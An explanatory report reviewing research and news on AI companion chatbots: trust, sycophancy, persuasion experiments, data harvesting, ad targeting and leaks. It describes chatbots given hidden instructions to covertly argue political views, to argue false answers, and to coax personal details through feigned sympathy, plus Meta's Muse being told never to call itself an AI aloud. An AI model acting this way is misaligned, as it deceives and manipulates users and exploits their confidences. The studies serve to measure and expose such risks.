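Participants also reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice. This is weak evidence that they trusted it, because a chatbot built to agree mostly repeats people's own plans, and it takes little trust to accept advice one already favours. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 55% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. People seem able to tell a sympathetic adviser from a sound one, even when they prefer the sympathetic one.

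### What people say, and what their chats show

Many people sound sceptical when researchers ask them directly about trust. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, half of the teenagers expressed scepticism about companions' advice, though younger teenagers were less wary than older ones.

In CompanionSim, Anthis and colleagues asked adults who rated simulated chats about cognitive and affective trust separately. Companionship behaviours lowered cognitive trust by 0.13 in the American study and by 0.04 in the larger study across four countries. Affective trust fell even less, and the American drop could have been chance.

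Claims of a relationship reduced trust the most. Raters placed less of both kinds of trust in a chatbot that called the user "my darling", and in one that mentioned having a sister. In the American study, even telling users that their feelings made sense reduced cognitive trust, and so did reminding them that they were talking to an AI.

These raters were outsiders and may have been harder to charm than a user who has chosen a romantic companion. But the results are evidence against the idea that warmth automatically makes a chatbot believable.

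Nguyen and colleagues read 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, after excluding those that were purely role-play. They marked every message in which a user showed one of 14 behaviours related to overreliance. Users treated the chatbot as a genuine companion with experiences of its own in 58 conversations (51%), and told it about their private lives in 35 (31%). In 22 (19%), users showed parasocial trust, which Nguyen and colleagues define as treating the chatbot's personalised advice or assessments as credible. In 13 (11%), users let it settle emotionally important questions, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship problem.

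Signs of closeness were therefore much more common than signs of belief. The real share of believers could be higher, because a user can accept what she reads without saying so in the chat. The same user could also defer to a companion on one point and resist it on another. One user said she would hold her companion responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and it went badly. But when the companion blamed her difficulties on her own emotional patterns, she told it that she was not naive and did not need rescuing.

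Nguyen and colleagues found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2% of conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The behaviours include confiding in the chatbot and treating it as a companion, which the researchers do not consider harmful in themselves.

Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%), mostly as negative feelings, such as anger and distress, or dependency on the chatbot. Emotional dependence was also one of the 14 behaviours, so overreliance and harm overlap partly by definition. The researchers could see only harms that came up in the chats, and people who donate their conversations may differ from those who don't, so neither percentage is a rate for companion users in general.

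### Believing a chatbot that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested belief more directly by checking whether people changed their minds when a chatbot told them something false. They used general assistants, to which participants had no attachment.

Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. On the first four questions, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Some participants were shown the correct answer after each conversation, and others never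 were. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the participant.

The table shows how often people came to accept the model's answer to that fifth question. In two experiments, they had been unsure about the question. In a third, they had answered it correctly and with great confidence, so the model was arguing for a false answer.

| Participant's starting point and the model's record | Saw correct answers | Did not see them |
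|---|---|---|
| Unsure; model always right so far | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure; model always wrong so far | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct; model always right so far | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct; model always wrong so far | 21% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers learned to discount a bad adviser, though not completely. Among people who did not see them, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the chatbot's influence, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The figures for unsure people overstate that influence, because the researchers estimated that about 40% of them would have switched answers anyway. The estimate for confident people was only about 3%, yet nearly half of them gave up a correct answer after a short conversation with a chatbot that had been wrong every time.

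In the experiment where unsure participants got no feedback, they rated the always-wrong model as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as readily. This may help reconcile the teenagers' scepticism with the evidence of persuasion, since someone who says in a survey that she distrusts companions' advice may still accept a particular piece of it.

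People are also unreliable when they report how easily they are fooled. After the phishing experiment, Jagatic and colleagues opened a blog to discuss it, which drew 440 posts in three days. Many posters insisted that they would never fall for such an email, and none admitted that they had.

People who learned that the model was unreliable still could not tell why. Those who had seen it get everything wrong thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them, when in fact it had been told to mislead them. A companion's user would have the same difficulty telling why it was wrong.

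In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human strangers given the same task. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. The gap was there from the first conversation, in which 83% of people who disagreed with the chatbot came round to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. People agreed with the chatbot more often even though 94% of those who talked to it correctly judged that it was an AI. Trust between friends usually builds over time, but trust in these chatbots was high from the start and fell mainly when people saw evidence of mistakes.

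The chatbot's arguments may explain its lead over the humans better than any special trust in machines. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it presumably knew more physics than a random stranger. In the experiment with confident participants, the model persuaded 42% of people when it could discuss the question but 17% when it only stated an answer. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. A companion can argue and flatter as well as any other chatbot, so it can mislead people even if they don't believe it as they would a friend.

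Quiz questions are very different from a troubled marriage. Little depended on the answers, and most participants were psychology undergraduates. But the lack of feedback is probably a bigger problem with companions than with quiz questions. Jones and colleagues point out that outcomes may be slow to arrive or hard to interpret, and that interpersonal questions may never have a definite answer. If a companion tells a woman that her sister is jealous of her, she may never find out whether that is true.

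### What a bond adds, and who is most exposed

These results fit together if people believe a chatbot mainly because it argues fluently and they often cannot check what it says, while feeling understood mainly affects how often they ask. Even if she believes each answer no more readily, a user who consults her companion every evening about her job, her husband and her savings gives it far more chances to mislead her than someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a factual question. Affection might also make each answer more convincing, but these studies cannot settle that because none compared the same advice from a long-standing companion, a new chatbot and a human friend.

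The risk is higher for people who are unsure of themselves. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who were less confident in their original answer were easier to persuade. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were the hardest to persuade. Someone who turns to a companion in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to feel confident or be inclined to think carefully.

Frequent AI users in the American CompanionSim study reported more trust of both kinds, whether or not the chatbot behaved like a companion. Frequent use may increase trust, or trusting people may use chatbots more. Raters in India and Nigeria were more trusting than those in the United States. Older raters reported less affective trust in both studies, and in the American study companionship behaviours put them off more than they did younger raters, so older people do not fit the stereotype of the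 easy victim, at least as raters. Similarly, younger teenagers were less sceptical of companions' advice than older ones.

The most exposed users are probably a small group. In Nguyen and colleagues' collection, a typical conversation with any overreliance contained four messages that showed it, while the two most intense conversations contained 534 between them. Some people also had nobody else to turn to, or felt that they had nobody. One user wrote that it made her sad to be venting to an AI because she had no one else. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, seeing the correct answers protected people. Outside the laboratory, a friend's second opinion can give some of the same protection, but a user without such a friend has to judge her companion's advice alone.

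## Whether familiarity makes users easier to persuade

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people talk to a chatbot that is new to them. If people are less wary of a chatbot they have used for weeks, those experiments understate how far a companion could change its user's mind. Some evidence suggests that people become more willing to take a chatbot's advice as they get used to it. But nobody has yet shown that familiarity makes deliberate persuasion more effective, and in the largest field experiment, a familiar assistant's subtle hints had very little effect.

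### Why it might

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives two reasons to expect more persuasion from a familiar chatbot. People may trust it more, especially if it draws on what they have told it before, and it can repeat its message for weeks. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) suggests that people who depend on a chatbot emotionally may also find it harder to notice when a reply deserves scepticism. It concedes that direct evidence is limited, and cites a study in which changes of belief on a general knowledge task depended more on how intelligent people thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was.

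Friendly talk may also make users easier to persuade. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites earlier work by Lucas and others, who found that small talk and self-disclosure build rapport that can help a conversational agent persuade. Users of AI companions may have had months of such conversation.

### Repeated conversations

The most direct support comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile drawn from a survey, and a third's had no information about its users. With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, thought it more competent, and said they were more inclined to take its advice. Closeness rose by 0.19 standard deviations a session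 and inclination to take advice by 0.08. These standard deviations exclude lasting differences between people, so the figures look larger than ordinary effect sizes.

Users did not feel closer to the chatbot when it had information about them. This may even have put them off at first, since after the first session both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the third group. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember by then, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. The gap narrowed over the week.

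The rise in advice-taking fits the hypothesis, but it is based on what people said they would do. The topic also changed every day, and people may have found the advice on some topics more welcome than on others. After the last session, Akbulut and colleagues tested judgement more directly by having the chatbot suggest new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ideas. The personalised groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the third group. But all three groups had spent the same five days with their chatbot, so the test cannot show whether familiarity itself made them less careful.

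In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. People's convictions changed little over the month. Those who trusted language models more reported more change of opinion, but they may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

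The participants' stable convictions are weak evidence against the hypothesis because the models were not set up to be very persuasive. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments and keep them on the subject. The screen also offered people ready-made ways to challenge the model, which a companion designed to exploit its user would not do.

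### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in conditions close to ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other common features, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks on the platform, such as planning trips, researching economic data and checking political claims. Their trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, which was more than their trust in AI in general rose.

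The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. A control group of 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but at the end they had one conversation, inside a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

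After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the covert group, though it should have been an easy subject. Politicians rarely discuss UBI, so many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and it can come up in talk about jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the subject at least once, and the chatbot had raised it in about 3.4% of their conversations.

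In a study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert effect was barely statistically significant, and the weekly surveys gave no clear sign that it grew over time. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot vote. The covert campaign would have shifted that vote by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the overt conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

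### Opportunity times effect

The average effect of a covert campaign is the share of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on them. If the 40% who never encountered the subject were unaffected, the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations implies an effect of about 0.057 on the other 60% (0.034 ÷ 0.60). This is less than a sixth of the effect of the overt conversation.

Velez and colleagues did a stricter version of this calculation. Some of the chatbot's mentions were too hedged to count as arguments, so they counted only people to whom it had argued for its assigned side at least once. Among people who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share counted this way by 51 percentage points.

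| Form of persuasion | People reached | Effect on each person reached | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert, counting any mention of UBI | 60% | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Covert, counting only arguments for the assigned side | 51% | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| One overt conversation | 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The overt conversation's average effect was about 10.6 times as large as the covert campaign's. The covert campaign's limited reach accounts for a factor of about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.60), and its weaker effect on each person reached accounts for the remaining factor of 6.3. A chatbot that slipped UBI into a conversation with every user would therefore still have had little effect if its remarks were no more persuasive than these.

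The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the overt one. But people who encountered UBI in covert conversations did so in nearly four of them on average, so the total amount of text was probably similar, at about 200 words. The overt conversation presented it all at once, as a sustained argument that people had to answer. The covert remarks came weeks apart in conversations about something else, and only about half of the conversations that mentioned UBI contained an argument for the assigned side. Replies meant to oppose UBI often began by acknowledging its benefits.

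More of these remarks did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. But the overall effect was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

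Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately but measured the covert effect at the end of eight weeks, when some people had not seen a remark about UBI for a long time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. If the overt UBI effect faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, or roughly twice the covert effect on each person reached. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was very small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

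Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.14 standard deviations per person reached, two-fifths of the overt effect. This suggests that the sixfold difference in effect probably reflects fading before the survey as well as the weakness of the remarks. The comparison is only suggestive, because these people were not a random subset.

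A pilot on the same platform tested covert persuasion when the subject was certain to come up. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot and, for half of them, secretly told the chatbot to argue that social media was good for mental health. This shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was close to zero after about nine weeks. A chatbot with a hidden aim can therefore be fairly persuasive when that aim shapes a whole conversation, though the effect may not last without reinforcement.

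### What the experiment says about familiarity

The field experiment did not test whether familiarity amplifies persuasion, because all participants had used the platform for four weeks before it began. The familiar assistant had less effect than a separate, unfamiliar chatbot that argued overtly inside a survey, but the assistant's attempts to persuade were also much shorter and less direct.

Two indirect comparisons suggest opposite answers. People who had trusted the platform beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The researchers had also tested the platform's two models on 1,000 people recruited online who had never used the platform. A single overt conversation about UBI moved them by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other, well above the 0.36 in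 the main experiment. This shows that a chatbot can be very persuasive without familiarity, but not that familiarity protects people, because the two samples differed in other ways.

The experiment was also a limited test of the effect of trust. Four weeks of errands and fact-checking raised trust by only 0.15 points, and participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year may trust it far more.

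### Warmth and knowing the user

Besides being familiar, a companion is usually warm and has a lot of information about its user. Neither the warmth nor the information seems to make it much more persuasive in a single conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, which gives any chatbot an advantage over an advertisement or a leaflet. Tailoring the arguments to the person added only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. The models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told just to be persuasive, and by 10.6 when told to supply facts and evidence. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

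The researchers tailored arguments to people's initial opinions, their reasons for them, and details such as age and political party. They didn't try to exploit the more intimate things a user may tell a companion, such as what she fears or whom she envies. The result is therefore better evidence about targeted political messages than about a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year.

Warmth may even make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about an invented city that needed flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve the budget and said how confident they were in the experts. They then talked to an assistant that used the same points each time to argue that the experts had exaggerated. Some got a warm version, which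 used greetings, praise and emojis. Some got explanations drawn from their own job, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualisation. Others got both or neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and contextualisation alone each reduced the assistant's effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, but the two together brought the effect back to roughly the plain assistant's level. The length and readability of the answers may account for part of this, since the two reductions were no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for them. Anthis and colleagues similarly found that American women trusted simulated chatbots less when the chatbots behaved like companions, while men's trust did not detectably change.

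Neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed how much people relied on the assistant's advice or trusted it. Whichever version they used, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

Yazan and colleagues also measured the two kinds of trust separately. When the analysis accounted for both, people with more cognitive trust in the assistant lost more confidence in the experts, while those with more affective trust lost less. A companion's bond is mostly affective, so this counts against the idea that feeling cared for makes people easier to persuade. But the researchers measured trust only after people had made their decisions, so they can't tell whether trust influenced those decisions. Friendly remarks such as "Great question" in a conversation about a flood budget are also very different from months of emotional support.

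### Why a companion may be different

People bring their personal problems to companions without prompting. On Velez and colleagues' platform, everyday talk of money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, and the covert chatbot could act only when an opportunity arose. A woman who has just lost her job may talk to her companion about money every evening. If users talked about money that often, the share of people reached in the opportunity calculation would be close to 100%.

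That alone would make little difference, because covert remarks as weak as those about UBI would still move her by only about 0.06 standard deviations. It matters more that she asks what she should do. A long answer to her question about her savings would not seem odd, as a sudden lecture on UBI would, so her companion can argue as directly as the overt chatbot did without revealing that it is trying to persuade her. For advice on her own life, the overt result is probably the better guide to how persuasive the companion could be.

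The bond may also make users less likely to leave when they notice that a chatbot is manipulating them. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But their trust in it did not measurably fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Velez and colleagues argue that companies that manipulate users risk losing them. That risk is smaller if users would grieve to leave, as many Replika users would.

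Persuasion may also depend on what a companion asks for. Holding an opinion about UBI requires no action, whereas a manipulative companion might try to get its user to buy something, send money or leave her husband. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for action on 14,779 British adults. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. They also made people somewhat more generous to the organisation behind it.

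The chatbot versions that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures. Supplying more facts helped to change attitudes but did not further increase signing, and the chatbot increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that experiments on attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. If a user already half wants to leave her job, a companion may be able to get her to quit without changing her attitude.

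Results also vary by topic. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with real money at stake in some of the choices. The influence of Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed between public policy, finance and health, and between countries. The model's use of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how many people it swayed. A weak effect on a policy opinion is therefore poor evidence of how people would respond to advice on their health or savings.

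### Why it may not be

Velez and colleagues chose UBI, a policy on which views were likely to be weakly held. But people know more about their own lives than about UBI, and a user may have very firm views about her sister. In Jones and colleagues' quiz experiments, confident people were much harder to sway than unsure ones. A companion would have the most influence over decisions its user is already torn about.

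People can also like advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed how to split money with a charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when real money was involved. Unlike the petition chatbots, these advisers were not necessarily trying to push people in one direction. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about the five-day study, where people only said they were more willing to take advice.

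Finally, familiarity may add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. One conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can shift opinions by half a standard deviation or more. In Yazan and colleagues' study, more than half of those who had sided with the experts changed their decision after a few minutes with an assistant they had never used before. A companion's main advantage may therefore be how often people consult it.

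### A trial that would decide

A decisive trial would randomly assign participants to be familiar or unfamiliar with a companion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for long-running studies in real settings, but even a long study can't isolate the effect of familiarity if every participant gets to know the chatbot. Half the participants would have to use the companion for a month or more, while the other half met it only on the last day. The companion would then argue for one option in a personal decision with some people in each half, using the same points with everyone, and discuss something neutral with the rest. If familiarity makes people easier to persuade, the argument should shift the choices of long-term users more than those of newcomers.

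Much of the method already exists. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play games for three weeks, which shows that researchers can ask people to take up a companion. Researchers could use Kirk and colleagues' steering technique to make some companions warm and others cold, and so separate the effect of affection from that of habit. The newcomers should be people who have never had a companion, because Hwang and colleagues found that experienced users carry over much of their old relationship to a new chatbot.

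The companion should argue for a poor option with some people and a good one with others. If familiar users followed both kinds of advice more often, they would have become more trusting in general. If they followed only the good advice more often, they would have learned when to rely on the companion, as one would hope. The researchers should also record what people choose and check again a month later, since opinions and actions can differ and the effects fade.

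The trial would need to be large. If familiarity made an overt conversation a quarter more persuasive, the effect would rise from 0.36 to 0.45 standard deviations. With measurements as precise as those of Velez and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 3,700 people, somewhat more than they randomised. For ethical reasons the choices could involve only small sums, so the trial would not show what a devoted user would do if her companion asked for her savings.

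## How companions draw out secrets, and where the secrets go

What a user tells her companion can hurt her even if she never takes its advice. The operator receives her messages as she sends them, and they may then reach an advertising system, a training set or a thief. Meta openly uses people's AI chats to choose the ads they see, and several companion apps have leaked intimate material. Reports of blackmail concern only one of those leaks, and the evidence in that case is thin.

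### Why people confide in a chatbot

Confiding in a person is risky. If a woman tells a friend that she has lost her job, the friend may think less of her or mention it to someone who knows her husband, and either way she has to face that friend again. A chatbot seems to carry none of these risks, which may be why people in Kirk and colleagues' trial were fairly comfortable confiding even in a cold model. Reciprocity probably also encourages people to confide, since they tend to answer one confidence with another.

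The chat window also looks private because it resembles a text conversation between two people. Freire and colleagues argue that once people think of a model as a companion, they bring to it many expectations from human relationships. One of these, presumably, is that a secret stays between the two who share it. The chatbot won't gossip about the user, but the operator has a copy of the conversation, and an employee or a thief who read it could.

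An operator can make a companion seem more like a private friend. Muse, a personal assistant that Meta released in September 2026, reads users' emails and messages and does chores such as ordering groceries. A journalist reviewed its internal instructions for TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). They include the lines "You are not a chatbot" and "You are becoming someone." They also direct Muse to strengthen its relationship with the user, partly by picking up inside jokes, and never to call itself an AI when speaking aloud.

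### A chatbot with instructions to pry

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much personal information people reveal to a chatbot whose maker wants their data. The researchers randomly assigned 502 adults to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three open models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3) with one of four strategies. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and knew only that the study concerned their experience of the chatbot. A program then counted the personal details in each conversation in 103 categories, from age to credit card numbers.

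| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Personal details disclosed | How people judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted, with no instruction to collect anything | Close to none for most people | Low risk |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal details throughout | The most, level with user benefit | Riskier and less trustworthy than benign |
| User benefit | Answered the person's request, then asked | The most, level with direct | Riskier and less trustworthy than benign |
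| Reciprocal | Answered and asked, but also sympathised, told short stories of other people's experiences and promised confidentiality | Fewer than direct or user benefit, more than benign | Less risky than direct or user benefit, and as trustworthy as benign |

More than 90% of the people who talked to a chatbot designed to seek personal information told it something personal. With the largest model, 39 of 40 people (97.5%) did so under the user-benefit strategy and 40 of 43 (93%) under the reciprocal strategy. The researchers gave 50 other people a form and told them that filling it in would make a chatbot more personal. Only 12 (24%) gave any details, and the three who completed every field all lied. This comparison probably overstates the effect of conversation, because people were told on the form that answering was optional and had not yet received anything in return.

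Much of the difference between the prying chatbots and the benign one comes from asking. The benign chatbot rarely requested personal details in about 85% of its conversations, so people had less occasion to give them. Comparing the reciprocal and user-benefit chatbots is more informative, because both answered the person's request and then asked for details, but the reciprocal ones also offered sympathy. Adding sympathy reduced the number of details people gave, so Zhan and colleagues are considering more than that number when they describe reciprocity as the most effective strategy.

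### Less data, but truer

The reciprocal chatbots got more honest answers than the other chatbots that pried. The researchers checked a sample of conversations for false details, mostly by comparing them with what participants had told the recruitment site. Of the 40 people they caught lying, 16 had talked to a direct chatbot, 17 to a user-benefit one, 4 to a reciprocal one and 3 to a benign one. The benign chatbots seldom asked for personal details, so people had little reason to lie to them. The reciprocal ones asked about as often as the direct and user-benefit ones, but people mostly told them the truth.

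People also noticed less. They complained of discomfort in 34% of conversations with direct chatbots and 19% with user-benefit ones. One participant who wanted advice on changing jobs was annoyed when a user-benefit chatbot asked for a name and age, and had to repeat the original question. The reciprocal chatbots tended to ask about whatever the person had just raised. When someone wanted ideas for a honeymoon, one asked how the couple had met. The participant replied that they had met at 16 and would marry in August, and that the participant's mother still opposed the match.

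This makes the reciprocal strategy the most worrying one for a companion to use. A scammer or blackmailer needs true details, and a user who realises that a chatbot is interrogating her can lie, refuse or leave. The direct chatbots collected more in a single session, but a sympathetic one might well collect more over several months, because people would be more willing to come back. This is a guess, since Zhan and colleagues tested only one session.

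The reciprocal instructions combined several tactics, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. A few participants found the stories about other people's experiences inauthentic. Similarly, raters in the CompanionSim study trusted a chatbot less when it mentioned having a sister. Nobody objected to the supportive tone, so a more careful attacker could keep it and leave out the stories.

Most of what people gave away was fairly harmless, such as their age, hobbies and country. Health and income came up less often. Participants may also have been more open because a university ran the study. But they had no bond with the chatbot, and the models were small by current standards. The largest of the three drew out the most information. People noticed that it asked for too much, but did not rate it as a greater privacy risk than the smaller ones.

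Zhan and colleagues built these chatbots for the experiment and did not show that anyone is using similar ones on the public. But little would prevent someone from doing so, because each chatbot needed only a page or so of written instructions, and several platforms let anyone publish a custom chatbot.

### What the operator keeps

Ordinary operators don't need to pry, because people volunteer so much. According to TIME, Muse updates its files every hour on the user and the people who appear in her chats, messages and emails. The files cover how she met them, what they argue about, and the "tensions and alliances" in her circle. If the woman who lost her job told Muse she was hiding it from her husband, Muse would probably create an entry for him too, even if he had never used the product. Meta did not dispute these findings. It said Muse remembers what matters to users, including what they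 choose to share about others, so that it can be helpful.

Muse also records things its users have not told it. Its instructions direct it to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to work out which prompts they respond to. One sample note that Meta wrote for the instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The note does not come from a real user's file, but it indicates what the files are for.

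Some participants defended themselves against Zhan and colleagues' chatbots by giving vague answers, such as a region instead of a country or an age range instead of an age. These answers may protect people less than they suppose. Earlier research that Zhan and colleagues cite found that language models can often be used to infer someone's location, age, sex or income from their writing.

Users can tell Muse to forget a secret, but the message in which they shared it may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to point this out. Users can also open and export the files Muse keeps on them, which lets them see more than most people know about what a companion has stored. It isn't clear how many users know the files exist.

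Meta has said it will offer an encryption option that would prevent even its own staff from seeing a user's Muse data, but it had not released the option as of October. Without it, employees could read these files, and users have to rely on the company's rules about access. This is not evidence that employees have read anyone's files.

Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, reports that Meta also trains its models on Muse conversations unless the user turns that setting off. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, and Zhan and colleagues cite an experiment that extracted names and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A companion user's secret could in principle surface the same way, though this is less likely than a leak of the original chat.

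Muse agents also pass on general lessons from their conversations, such as when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Removing names works well enough for general lessons but poorly for life stories. Zhan and colleagues had their participants' permission to publish anonymised transcripts but decided not to, because they could not reliably hide the participants' identities. Their invented example is an academic who mentions the year of a doctorate, a promotion, a popular online course and a move into industry. Anyone with access to LinkedIn could probably find that person.

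### From a confidence to an advertisement

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. Meta's announcement (2025) gives the harmless example of someone who chats about hiking and might later see ads for hiking boots. More than a billion people used Meta AI every month at the time, and the policy applies in most regions. People can adjust their ad preferences, but according to Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025), anyone who uses Meta AI cannot opt out.

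Meta says it does not show people ads based on conversations about their health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The list includes much of what people confide, but not unemployment, debt, loneliness, bereavement or a failing marriage. Meta also states this exclusion only for ads, not for the posts and videos it recommends.

The woman's message about her job could therefore affect the ads in her feed, even if no advertiser ever sees it. There is no evidence that Meta targets people who have just lost their jobs. But if a loan offer appeared on Instagram two days later, she would have no obvious reason to connect it with what she had told the chatbot. That would make the influence harder to notice than in Erickson's fake friend dilemma, where the chatbot itself promotes the product and a suspicious user can question what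 it says.

Meta can also collect information about people who don't use its AI. According to *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), Instagram's revised privacy policy covers what users tell Meta's AI about others. If a woman asked it how to help her sister through unemployment, Meta could collect what she said about her sister.

A chatbot can also receive information about its user from outside the conversation. In June 2026 Meta announced that it would use data it receives from other businesses to personalise its AI's replies (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). Users can turn off this personalisation, but Meta will still collect the data. A chatbot might then seem to understand its user partly because Meta knows what she has looked at in online shops.

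Few users are likely to know any of this. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to US regulators that Meta did not disclose the advertising plan until two years after it launched its AI features. Meta then emailed users a brief notice that it would use their interactions with AI "to personalize your experiences and ads."

By contrast, Meta says it does not share Muse data with its advertising system and expects to earn money from Muse through a small fee on transactions. This removes one reason to exploit what users confide, but a company that earns a fee when users buy something still benefits from knowing when they are easiest to persuade. Fried adds that some of Muse's privacy protections don't apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or its own app, so users need to know which product they are using to know what may happen to what they confide.

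### Leaks

Smaller companies often promise more privacy than Meta but protect it less well. Muah.ai, which offered sexual and romantic companions, advertised "absolute privacy" and encrypted communication, and said it sold no data to third parties. In September 2024 a hacker stole its database. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) reports that the hacker got in easily and described the site as "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together." Muah.ai may have kept its promise not to sell data, but that didn't protect users from theft. Encrypting messages only between the user's phone and the company also does little to protect them if the company then keeps a readable copy.

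In April 2026 intruders also took data from My Lovely AI, which generates "AI girlfriends" and sexual images. The data then appeared on a dark web forum, according to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users*.

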